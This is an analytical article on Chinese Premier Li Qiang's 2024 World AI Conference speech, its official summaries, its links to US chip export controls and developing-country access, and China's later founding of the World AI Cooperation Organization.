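# Premier Li Qiang's opening speech at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai

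## The occasion and the official account of the speech

On 4 July 2024 Li Qiang, the premier of China, opened the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai with a speech on how countries should develop and govern artificial intelligence. He asked them to cooperate on research and trade, help developing countries share the benefits, and agree on common rules. WAIC is China's main annual AI conference, and in 2024 it included a diplomatic meeting for the first time, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. The United States was by then limiting the sale of advanced chips to China, and some of Li's phrases about trade and fair treatment relate to that dispute. Nearly everything on record about the speech comes from summaries by the Chinese government and its news media.

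### Li Qiang and the conference before 2024

As premier, Li Qiang heads the State Council, China's cabinet, and directs the ministries that write regulations and run industrial policy. Xi Jinping, the president and Communist Party leader, ranks above him, and the party leadership settles broad policy before the cabinet carries it out. Li sits on the Standing Committee of the party's Political Bureau, the small group at the top of the system, according to the World Economic Forum's profile page *Li Qiang*. *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the 2025 conference from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes him as China's second-ranked official. A premier's speech at such an event is best read as settled government policy and is poor evidence of what Li himself thinks about AI.

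Li had spoken at the conference before, as party secretary of Shanghai, the city's most powerful post. At the first conference, in September 2018, he read out Xi's letter of congratulation (He Wei, *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world*, 2018). At the 2021 opening ceremony, he promoted AI as a driver of the city's own digital transformation, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Global experts in the field of artificial intelligence gathered in Shanghai today* (2021). In 2024 he returned as premier to address other governments.

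In between, the conference had grown mainly as a technology fair with scientific and business talks around it. The 2018 edition drew 72,000 guests from more than 40 countries. The best-known event of the 2019 edition was a conversation between Elon Musk and Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba. In 2020 the organisers moved much of the programme online, and by 2023 the fashionable subject was generative AI. These details come from *WORLD-CLASS PLATFORM FOR AI COOPERATION AND EXCHANGE* (Yuan, 2025), a promotional feature in the state newspaper China Daily. Its tone is admiring, but the outline is probably sound.

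### What the High-Level Meeting changed

Central government bodies had co-hosted the conference from the start, so it was already a national event before 2024. USITO's *China's top leadership endorses artificial intelligence* (2018) lists the hosts of the first edition: the state planning commission, the ministries for science and for industry, the internet regulator, the national academies of science and engineering, and the Shanghai government. In 2024, the ministries taking part changed. In March, SMM's *2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference Scheduled to be Held in Shanghai* (2024), a notice from a market news service, did not yet list the Foreign Ministry as a host. By the city's press briefing on 20 June, the Foreign Ministry was listed first, the Education Ministry had joined, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering had dropped out. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's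 *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024) names nine hosts: eight central bodies and Shanghai.

The Foreign Ministry's purpose was diplomatic. China Trade News (2024) reported that the High-Level Meeting was new that year and that China would use it to present its position on the global governance of AI. The ministry's representative at the briefing, Sun Xiaobo, was identified in the same report as head of the arms control department, which suggests that the ministry treated AI at least partly as a security matter. Sun said that China wanted wide participation and decisions by consensus, with respect for differences between national policies. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024), he also announced a forum on global governance, chaired by a Science Ministry representative, where government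 officials and leaders of international organisations would set out their policies.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, also describes a ministerial roundtable where more than 30 nations discussed "AI safety bottom lines", meaning limits that AI systems or their developers should not cross. By Concordia AI's count, forums on safety and governance rose from 10 of the conference's 133 in 2023 (about 7.5 per cent) to 15 of 107 in 2024 (14 per cent). Concordia AI classified the forums itself and hosted one of the 15, so another counter might classify some differently, though probably not enough to reverse the increase.

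Even so, roughly six forums in seven were about something else. The High-Level Meeting added diplomacy, but the conference was still a trade fair, and its commercial side was larger than ever. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024), more than 500 companies showed over 1,500 exhibits, and the organisers reported 24 industrial projects worth more than 40 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion).

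The opening speaker's rank also suggests what the government wanted from the event. In 2018 the most senior speaker was Liu He, a vice-premier. According to Concordia AI, no official as senior as the premier had attended before 2024. Li returned in 2025, and Xi gave the keynote in July 2026, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University. In hindsight, Li's 2024 appearance looks like the first of several steps that raised the conference's status.

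### The opening ceremony

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning announced two days beforehand that Li would speak, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier to attend 2024 World AI Conference* (2024). Two China Daily pieces published on the same day give different lengths for the event. Cao's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) gives three days, while the editorial *AI must be harnessed to serve the greater good* (2024) gives four. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Schedule for WAIC 2024* (2024) explains the difference: the forums ran from 4 to 6 July and the exhibition from 4 to 7 July. The closing ceremony took place on 6 July.

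About 1,000 people attended the opening. Cao and the Foreign Ministry both count Chinese and foreign guests in that figure, though some English reports can be read as counting only foreigners. The ministry named three foreign guests: Luís Roberto Barroso, president of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court; Dilma Rousseff, a former president of Brazil who ran the New Development Bank, which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded; and Gerd Müller, the German director general of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which promotes industry in developing countries. None of the three was a serving minister from the United States or Europe, but American companies took part in the conference. Tesla and Microsoft exhibited, and Cao quotes the chief executive of Synopsys, an American maker of chip-design software, in favour of global collaboration.

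According to UNIDO (2024), Müller warned in his own speech that the gap in AI between developed and developing countries was widening, and he and China's industry minister, Jin Zhuanglong, launched a UNIDO centre in Shanghai for AI in manufacturing. Concordia AI, whose staff attended, reported that Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, announced the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, a non-binding text. Afterwards Li toured the exhibition with the foreign guests.

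### The Foreign Ministry's summary

The fullest official account in English is *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It is timestamped 22:50 on the day of the speech, and about 450 words of it cover the speech itself.

According to this account, Li began with the letter he had read aloud six years earlier, in which Xi wrote that a new generation of AI was giving fresh momentum to the economy and society and changing how people work and live. Chinese official speeches conventionally open with the top leader's words. Li then said that new AI technologies, business models and applications had become an important force behind a new technological and industrial revolution, and that AI also faced new challenges in "law, security, employment and moral ethics".

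That list of challenges had already appeared in He Wei's report of the 2018 letter, which gives law, security, employment, ethics and governance, in that order. ChatGPT had since been released and investment had surged, and by 2024 governments were arguing about risks that few officials had raised in 2018. Because the summary repeats the approved list, it gives little indication of which dangers worried the Chinese government most in the summer of 2024.

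Li then said that China had embraced the "intelligent revolution" while attaching great importance to the security and governance of AI. As evidence, he cited the Global AI Governance Initiative and a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity building that the UN General Assembly had adopted three days earlier.

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a statement of principles that Xi announced in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. It states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, calls for testing and assessment based on the level of risk, and supports discussion at the United Nations of an international body to govern AI. The initiative is not binding, even on China, but it has had some effect on domestic work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* describes a safety framework that a Chinese standards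 committee issued in September 2024 as part of implementing the initiative. The framework covers risks such as the misuse of AI for biological weapons and AI becoming uncontrollable.

From China's record Li moved to an appeal. The speed of AI development, he said, made it urgent for countries to discuss the subject in depth and build consensus. He then made three suggestions, which take up a little under half of the summary's account of the speech:

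- **Cooperate on innovation.** Countries should promote joint research, data flows across borders, free trade in equipment and connected facilities. They should also exchange researchers and keep industrial supply chains secure and stable.
- **Spread the benefits.** Countries should create an "open, fair and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development and help developing countries with capacity building, that is, with the skills and infrastructure to develop and use AI themselves. Small firms and ordinary people should have cheap AI services that are easy to use.
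- **Govern together.** Countries should coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards and set up an international mechanism open to all. The aim is AI that stays "safe, reliable, and controllable" and in line with human interests and values.

### A summary and a full text

Official Chinese summaries of leaders' speeches are written almost entirely in indirect form, with verbs such as "pointed out" and "stressed", and their writers decide how much space each subject gets. The summary of Li's speech therefore doesn't show which phrases are his exact words, what examples he gave, or how long he spent on each subject. Its 450 words take three or four minutes to read aloud, and the speech was presumably longer.

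The summary also varies in length and substance between outlets. *Chinese premier urges consensus-building among countries on AI development* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives only the titles of the three suggestions. So does the state broadcaster CGTN's *Chinese premier urges consensus-building among countries on AI development* (2024), which drew on Xinhua. Both omit the free trade in equipment, the data flows and the non-discriminatory environment, which are the parts of the speech closest to the dispute with the United States.

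China Daily's *推动人工智能共治共享,世界需要“中国方案”* (2024), the Chinese edition of the newspaper's editorial, allows a partial check on the ministry's English. It sets out the three suggestions in wording that matches the ministry's almost clause by clause. It includes the phrase "open, fair and non-discriminatory" (开放、公平、非歧视), so the phrase was not added in translation. The English is looser in one place, where the ministry has "digital divide" and the Chinese has 智能鸿沟 ("intelligence gap"), meaning the gap between countries that benefit from AI and those that do not. The close match also suggests that both texts come from a single authorised summary, in which case their agreement does not independently confirm what Li said.

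No full text of the speech seems to be public. Searches in Chinese for a transcript and a complete video found only summaries, but they were not exhaustive, and a recording may exist. Li's speeches to international audiences are sometimes published in full. Nine days earlier, on 25 June 2024, he opened the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in the Chinese city of Dalian, and the Forum carries the Chinese text of that address under the label "full text" (全文). Nobody has publicly explained why the Shanghai speech has not appeared in full.

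Chinese leaders' remarks on AI are often made public only in summary. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's collection, notes that Xi gave his richest earlier speeches on AI in closed study sessions of the Political Bureau, and that outsiders saw only summaries. The summary of Li's 2024 speech may leave out detail, as the one from the 2025 conference did. Concordia AI's staff heard Li speak in 2025 and reported that his full remarks, which also went unpublished, explored some topics in greater depth than the official summary. They had attended in 2024 too, but in their brief account of that ceremony they reported only that Li gave opening remarks. The ministry's summary of the 2024 speech does not mention the United States or chips, but without a transcript it is impossible to say whether Li did.

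## Open cooperation and the objection to technology barriers

Li's first suggestion, on cooperation in innovation, mostly listed things that governments should let across their borders. The official summary doesn't explain any of them, and whether they amount to a complaint about the United States depends partly on what each would require.

### What the first suggestion would require of governments

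In "joint technological research" (技术联合攻关), the verb 攻关, literally "to storm a mountain pass", is the usual term in Chinese policy for an organised push to solve a hard technical problem. This goes beyond academics writing papers together, since governments would have to fund shared projects, agree on who owns the results and let foreign partners see technology they might prefer to keep to themselves. Exchanging researchers requires visas and the same willingness to share. American law makes joint research and exchanges difficult, because showing controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export even when nobody leaves the country.

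A company that trains or runs a model in several countries has to move data between them. To meet Li's request on data flows, governments would have to permit these transfers and, in practice, accept that other countries' laws protect the data well enough.

Free trade in equipment (设备自由贸易) would require the biggest change from Washington. The word 设备 covers hardware and machinery in general and is also the standard term for chipmaking machines. Taken literally, granting the request would let companies sell servers, AI processors and chipmaking tools abroad without a licence. The summary doesn't specify which equipment Li meant, but it is hard to think of any other AI equipment whose sale was seriously disputed in 2024.

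The connected facilities Li mentioned were presumably networks and data centres that work together across borders. Governments would need common technical standards, and some would have to let foreign firms build or run part of their infrastructure. The wording resembles 设施联通 ("facilities connectivity"), a standing aim of the Belt and Road programme, so Li may have been thinking of Chinese construction abroad as much as of links with rich countries.

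Stable supply chains require governments not to cut off foreign factories from things they depend on. This requirement would apply to China too. It had been restricting exports of some industrial materials since 2023, according to *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs on a later trade truce. The truce covered rare earths, graphite and chipmaking metals such as gallium and germanium.

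AFP's *Chinese premier calls for international AI cooperation* (2024) gives the clearest account of Li's reason for wanting cooperation. He asked countries to adopt "more open mindsets" and argued that they should join forces because "each country has its own advantages in its AI technology, data and market". This is the ordinary economic argument that trading partners with different strengths both gain from exchange. It works less well between military rivals, because each may count the other's gain as its own loss. It also suited China, which had a huge market and plenty of data but was short of the best chips.

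### The case that Li was objecting to US policy

The argument starts from US export restrictions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had limited sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022. In October 2023 it restricted more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the licence requirement for such equipment to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

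The most recent step before the speech took effect on 7 May 2024, when Washington revoked licences for some chip exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, after it unveiled a computer with an Intel AI chip. *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei* (Clarke, 2024) gives this date, citing the two American chipmakers' filings with the securities regulator. AFP's report puts the revocation in April, probably because it merged two events. TechNode's *US revokes licenses for chip shipments to Huawei, impacting Intel and Qualcomm* (2024) places the laptop's launch in April and the first notices to companies on 7 May. The decision may not have affected many chips, according to Fortune (2024), but it was less than two months old when Li spoke.

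Licensing chip sales by country is incompatible with the free trade in equipment that Li asked for. It also seems incompatible with an "open, fair and non-discriminatory environment", if that means that no country is singled out for exclusion. However, in the official summary the phrase appears in Li's second suggestion, next to help for developing countries, so he may have been addressing governments in Africa or Southeast Asia more than the US government.

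The most useful evidence about the phrase is the 1 July UN resolution that Li cited. Paragraph 6 of *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024) calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" throughout the life of AI systems. *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed* (Zhang, 2024), a China Daily report, gives a version closer to Li's, "an open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment". If the summary follows his words, Li dropped "business" and spoke of the environment for AI development, which would include research and infrastructure as well as commerce.

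China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, linked the phrase to American policy when he met reporters on the day of the vote. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, he said China did not think that US actions fostered an inclusive business environment. He was objecting to a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu called it a sanction, asked Washington to lift it and said it would "divide the world" over AI standards and rules. He was therefore using almost the same phrase against the United States three days before Li spoke. Fu was talking about investment, so applying his remark to chip sales is an inference, but a small one, because the limits on investment and on chip sales were both meant to slow China in the same technologies.

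A bigger difficulty is that the United States co-sponsored the resolution, as Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) reports. China had co-sponsored, at the last minute, the American resolution of 21 March 2024 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, the General Assembly's first on the subject. Neither resolution is binding, and the United States could vote for the July one and still refuse chip licences. The July text excludes military AI, supports technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", and applies its paragraph on non-discrimination to AI systems that are "safe, secure and trustworthy", which is the American formula. The phrase became a criticism of the United States when Fu explained it that way, and there is no record of Li doing the same.

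The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's English version of the conference's declaration, the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), calls for platforms to help technology transfer, for "fair distribution of AI infrastructure" and for countries to "avoid technical barriers". It also calls for equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries "without any form of discrimination". The phrase "technical barriers" is ambiguous because trade lawyers use it for incompatible product standards. Here it more likely means restrictions on access, since it appears in a sentence about sharing technology and infrastructure.

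This is good evidence that the Chinese government objected to US technology controls in July 2024 and wanted its AI diplomacy to reflect that objection, but it is weaker evidence of what Li said in his speech.

### Who spoke of barriers and decoupling

Chinese officials have two stock terms for the policies they object to, 技术壁垒 ("technology barriers") and 脱钩断链 ("decoupling and breaking supply chains"). Neither appears in the account of Li's three suggestions in China Daily's Chinese edition, and the English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has no equivalent of either.

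Neither the official summary nor the foreign reporters who quoted lines missing from it record Li using the words "barriers" or "decoupling". AFP quotes the phrase "more open mindsets". Semafor's *China tries to keep up with AI curve* (2024) reports that he called for an open environment, and Yeni Şafak's *No country can stay out of risks brought by AI* (2024) reports that he wanted a "fair and open" one. He may have used stronger language in a passage that nobody reported, but present evidence does not support attributing either word to him.

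On 7 July, soon after Li's speech, Xinhua said in a video commentary on the conference that China firmly opposed "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙) in AI and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral sanctions to create barriers to development. "Small yard, high fence" was the Biden administration's description of its policy of tight controls on a narrow set of technologies. In the next sentence, Xinhua repeated most of Li's list as the alternative. It didn't attribute either sentence to Li, but a reader could easily believe he had said both. The commentary also quotes the Declaration in Chinese, where "technical barriers" is 技术壁垒. The stock term was therefore in the conference's official text, though not in Li's reported remarks.

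Discussing the conference on 11 July, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called "decoupling" and "high fences" short-sighted and self-defeating, according to Global Times' *China advocates global collaboration on AI innovation, opposes ‘decoupling’ attempt* (2024). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, has explicitly linked open cooperation with the objection to decoupling. In a speech at the United Nations, translated by Geopolitechs, he asked for AI to remain "interconnected without decoupling" and for equal treatment "without discrimination", then called for an "open, inclusive, and non-discriminatory environment for AI development", which is nearly Li's phrase.

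Li was blunter a year later. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reports that he warned at the 2025 conference that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. It is easy to read the 2024 speech as if it contained the same warning.

### The security argument and China's reply

American officials defend the controls on grounds of national security. When the Commerce Department confirmed the Huawei revocations, a spokesperson said it continually assessed how controls could best protect "our national security and foreign policy interests", according to SiliconANGLE's *US revokes export licenses that allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips* (2024). The worry is that advanced chips are dual-use. The same processor can train a shopping assistant or a military system, and the seller can't tell which after the sale. Controlling sales by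 country is crude, but it doesn't depend on trusting buyers about how they will use the chips.

This argument would be easier to reconcile with the UN resolution if the controls were aimed only at the Chinese armed forces, but they seem to go further. Fortune reported that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman briefed on the Huawei decision, described it as key to preventing China from developing advanced AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim since 2022 as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed for frontier AI, for both military and civilian purposes. American officials might answer that the most capable civilian models are themselves a security matter. That is a serious answer, but it leaves very little of AI outside the exception.

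China's reply has hardly changed since 2024. In May of that year, its Foreign Ministry said the Huawei decision overextended the concept of national security and suppressed Chinese companies without justification, according to EqualOcean's *Intel and Qualcomm Hindered in Chip Exports to Huawei* (2024). Xi objected to the "overstretching" of national security at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, as Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) reports. This complaint about degree implies that security can justify some restrictions, and China relies on security to justify its own.

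### Li's standard in two cases

If a Chinese cloud company had ordered several thousand of Nvidia's best AI chips on the day of the speech, Nvidia would have needed a US licence, and officials would have started from a presumption that they should refuse it. A refusal would have violated Li's standard both by blocking trade in equipment and by doing so because of the buyer's nationality. Ordering through a subsidiary in another country would not have helped, because since November 2023 the licence requirement has depended on where a company is headquartered, regardless of where its offices are. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the BIS guidance confirming this.

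Under China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, a company must pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" or personal data about large numbers of people out of the country. The internet regulator loosened these rules in March 2024 by exempting many routine transfers, but still required the assessment for the most sensitive ones.

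The assessment restricts the cross-border flow of data that Li called for, and the official summary mentions no exception for it. The Declaration is more careful. It supports the "free and orderly flow of data in accordance with the law", which lets each government decide what the law allows. China does better on discrimination, because its assessment applies to data going to any foreign country, whereas the American chip rules sort buyers by where their parent company is based.

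So the two policies are not equivalent, and China has some basis for calling the American one more discriminatory. But if "free flow" allows a Chinese security review, "free trade in equipment" presumably allows an American one. The dispute is then over how wide the security exception should be, and the reports of Li's speech don't help settle that.

### The restrictions since 2024

US export policy tightened and then loosened after the speech. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law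 journal article.

On 15 January 2026, case-by-case review replaced the presumption of refusal for that class of chip. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, which include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, third-party testing there, and checks on customers and remote users. The chips also incur a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States for testing. The imaginary cloud company would now have some chance of getting H200s, but on terms that a company in an unrestricted country doesn't face.

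Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which let them use American chips without importing any. The policy tightened again on 19 November 2026, when a rule took effect that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country.

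Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is small for a modern data centre. Linked sites count together, and centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

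The stated purpose is to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) notes that the most advanced AI chips remain barred from sale to China altogether. Li's list covered equipment, but renting a remote computer is a service, so the dispute now extends beyond his wording. His point about discrimination may have become stronger, because a Malaysian company now needs a licence for chips that a nearby American competitor may be able to buy without one, even though Washington's concern is about China.

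Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry used those words to describe the rule and said it disrupted the stability of global industrial and supply chains. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry made the same complaint about semiconductor supply chains and threatened countermeasures. Li's 2024 list also included the stability of industrial and supply chains. The later statements don't prove what he meant by the phrase, but they show how readily Chinese officials use it against US controls.

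Chinese companies have released many open models, which anyone can download and run. These models are probably the strongest practical evidence that China means what it says about openness. In DigiChina's July 2026 collection, Rebecca Arcesati mentions media reports that China may itself impose some limits on access to them. She finds it unclear whether the motive is concern about safety or fear that Chinese know-how will leak abroad.

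In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes that Xi restated his support for open-source AI at the 2026 conference, but she still expects stricter rules on what Chinese developers may release. If those rules applied to every user, China could defend them as it defends its data laws. Blocking downloads by users in particular countries would be much harder to reconcile with what Li asked for in 2024.

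## Developing countries and shared rules for AI

Few developing countries could have paid for several thousand advanced AI chips in 2024, even with an American licence. Li's second suggestion dealt with what these countries lacked, and his third with rules that all countries might share. China has since set up programmes and an international organisation to pursue both aims, though the speech may have had little influence on this.

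### The intelligence gap

The digital divide separates people who have a usable internet connection from people who don't. A country can close this divide and still be disadvantaged by the intelligence gap, the term used in China Daily's Chinese account of the speech. For example, a clinic in rural Tanzania might have a good mobile connection but gain little from AI because the models handle its patients' language badly and nobody on the staff can adapt them.

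Some English reports translated the Chinese term more closely than the official "digital divide". MLex's *Chinese premier calls for a more inclusive development of artificial intelligence* (2024) uses "AI divide", and Anadolu Agency's *Chinese Premier warns* (2024) uses "intelligence gap". By 2026 Chinese officials had a single term for both problems, 数智鸿沟. Yunnan province's Foreign Affairs Office translates it as "AI and digital divides" in a bilingual text.

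According to Anadolu Agency, Li said that around 2.5 billion people were still offline and that many developing countries "have not really benefited" from AI. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that about 2.6 billion people were offline in 2023. It has since revised its estimates and now gives about 2.3 billion for 2024. Li's figure falls between the two and was a fair approximation. It is the one statistic that reporters quote from the speech, but it measures the older problem of internet access. It leaves out everyone who has a phone but no useful AI on it, so the gap in access to AI is probably wider than the figure suggests.

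Li proposed remedies for both the digital divide and the intelligence gap. Besides capacity building and cheap AI services, he asked for wider access to networks, computing power and data. The Chinese term for this wider access, 普惠化, means making something available to everyone at an affordable price. Access to networks would narrow the digital divide, while computing power and data matter more for the intelligence gap. Computing power is the expensive part, because somebody has to build data centres or rent space in them. The official summary mentions no money, targets or deadlines.

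Cheap services would also suit Chinese companies. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that China's open models appeal to users across the developing world and often cost less than American ones.

### "Common wealth" and "common heritage"

Li also argued for sharing AI on principle. In Anadolu Agency's English report, he called it "the common wealth of mankind" and said that true development is "when everyone develops together". The official summary omits this passage, and the translations differ. Yeni Şafak ran the same Anadolu story with "commonwealth", which is probably a slip because the word usually means a political community. *AI is Humanity's Common Asset*, an article in South Korea's Asia Business Daily, uses "common heritage" in its text instead.

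None of these reports gives the original Chinese wording. Li probably said 共同财富, where 财富 is the ordinary word for wealth. Xi used the same noun for AI in 2026, and the official translators rendered it as "asset". Both "wealth" and "asset" are acceptable translations. People describe science and literature in similar terms without meaning that anyone should give up what they own.

"Common heritage" would be a stronger claim, because it is a term in international law. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applies it to the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction. No state may claim sovereignty there, an international authority controls mining, and the benefits must go to humanity as a whole. A similar rule for AI might put an international body in charge of the most advanced models and require their developers to share the proceeds. China has not proposed such a rule, and its own AI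 companies would be worse off under one. The convention's Chinese text also uses a different expression, 共同继承财产 ("jointly inherited property"), so "heritage" is most likely a loose translation.

### Rules, control and the risks Li named

Technical standards have the clearest practical use of the things Li asked governments to coordinate in his third suggestion. A standard might set out how to test whether a model will help a user write malicious code. If countries accepted the same test, a developer could run it once and sell the model in all of them.

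He also asked for an "international mechanism with universal participation". "Mechanism" is vague and could mean an annual meeting or a treaty organisation. "Universal participation" is more definite, since it excludes arrangements that a few rich countries make among themselves, such as the G7's work on AI. Rules made by seeking broad consensus among all countries are likely to be weak.

The aim was AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable", but two of these words are ambiguous. The Chinese word for "safe", 安全, covers both accidents and security threats, and the official summary translates it both ways. "Controllable" (可控) is even harder to interpret. Rebecca Arcesati explains in DigiChina's collection that Chinese policymakers may use it to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, so the word alone doesn't show that Li was worried about AI systems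 escaping human control.

The list of risks repeats four areas from Xi's 2018 letter, including law and ethics, but doesn't mention loss of control. Anadolu Agency quotes Li as saying that AI's risks are "our common challenges" and that no country can stay out of them, but it doesn't report which risks he meant. The conference's declaration was more specific and, according to Concordia AI, called for preventing AI from being used by terrorists or for hacking.

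Li had spoken more directly in January 2024, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Caixin's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024) reports him saying that humans must control machines and not the other way round. The Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder quotes him calling for "a red line that must not be crossed". In that quotation, he bases the red line on the need to guide AI towards human progress. Concordia AI later summarised Li as calling human control a red line, which joins two remarks that appear separately in the press reports. That reading is reasonable, but the difference matters to anyone citing his Davos remarks as a Chinese commitment.

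The remarks are also missing from the Forum's full text of Li's address, *Special Address by H.E. Li Qiang* (2024), which mentions AI only once, in a list of technologies that China is adopting. Business Recorder places the red-line remark in "a speech", and *From Sam Altman to António Guterres* (Whiting, 2024) attributes Li's description of AI as a "double-edged sword" to the special address. Li probably made the remarks in conversation with Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder. Caixin's photograph shows the two men talking, and Trivium China's *LQ on AI at WEF* (2024) notes that Li took part in a question-and-answer session.

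A year later, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang was also answering Schwab when he compared AI to a car on a fast road, whose driver can't accelerate confidently without control of the brakes (Cao, 2025). Chinese leaders may simply say more about control when asked. These are only two cases, but they are a reason not to treat the Shanghai summary as a complete account of Li's concerns.

In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said he wanted AI "always under human control" and called for measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控), according to the full English text (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Arcesati calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She is less sure that he meant what AI safety researchers mean, which is systems acting against their developers' intentions. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the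 day before the speech, seemed to define human control more broadly, to include preserving people's own judgement and power.

In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests that the tone changed because Chinese models had approached the frontier, and officials could no longer treat the dangers of very capable systems as distant. This would help explain why the 2024 list of risks was old-fashioned. It doesn't explain why Li had already talked about control at Davos, so the government may have changed only its emphasis and how much it chose to publish.

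### From the proposals to WAICO

China's first step after the speech was the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced at a UN summit in September 2024. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) gives the plan's purpose as closing the AI and digital divides so that the Global South, roughly the world's developing countries, benefits fairly. When Xi listed China's contributions in 2026, he mentioned the plan's publication but no results from it. In December 2024 China formed a Group of Friends for AI capacity building at the UN, an informal group of interested governments with no power to make rules. Concordia AI found public details of the group's plans "sparse", so its main result in 2024 was another forum for discussion.

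At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, Li went further and proposed, on China's behalf, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. The Cyprus Mail quotes him describing global AI governance as "fragmented". Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) found few other details, but it lists three goals that closely match the headings of Li's 2024 speech. A year later the state broadcaster CCTV described WAICO's planned work.

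| Subject | Li's suggestions, July 2024 | WAICO's goals, July 2025 | WAICO's planned work, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Deepen cooperation and release the "intelligence dividend" | Deepen cooperation and unlock AI dividends | Match countries' needs with suppliers; support industrial and open-source projects |
| Developing countries | Promote inclusive development and close the intelligence gap | Promote inclusive development and close the AI divide | Training, joint research and technical cooperation, as the first priority |
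| Governance | Strengthen joint governance and ensure AI for good | Strengthen coordinated governance for beneficial AI | Support the UN and carry out its Global Digital Compact |

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Besides ten African and twelve Asian countries, TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. CCTV reported that eight more countries signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By 9 November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. WAICO may be open to all, but that is only about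 a fifth of the UN's membership, and none of the members named in these reports belongs to the G7 or the European Union.

WAICO was also still being set up in November. Xi had announced in July that it had "come into being", but the Foreign Ministry was still talking about getting it into operation, and China had just become the first member to ratify the agreement. According to CCTV, membership won't affect cooperation with other partners or unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development. These terms make joining easy, but they also suggest that WAICO will do more to arrange projects than to enforce the common rules in Li's third suggestion.

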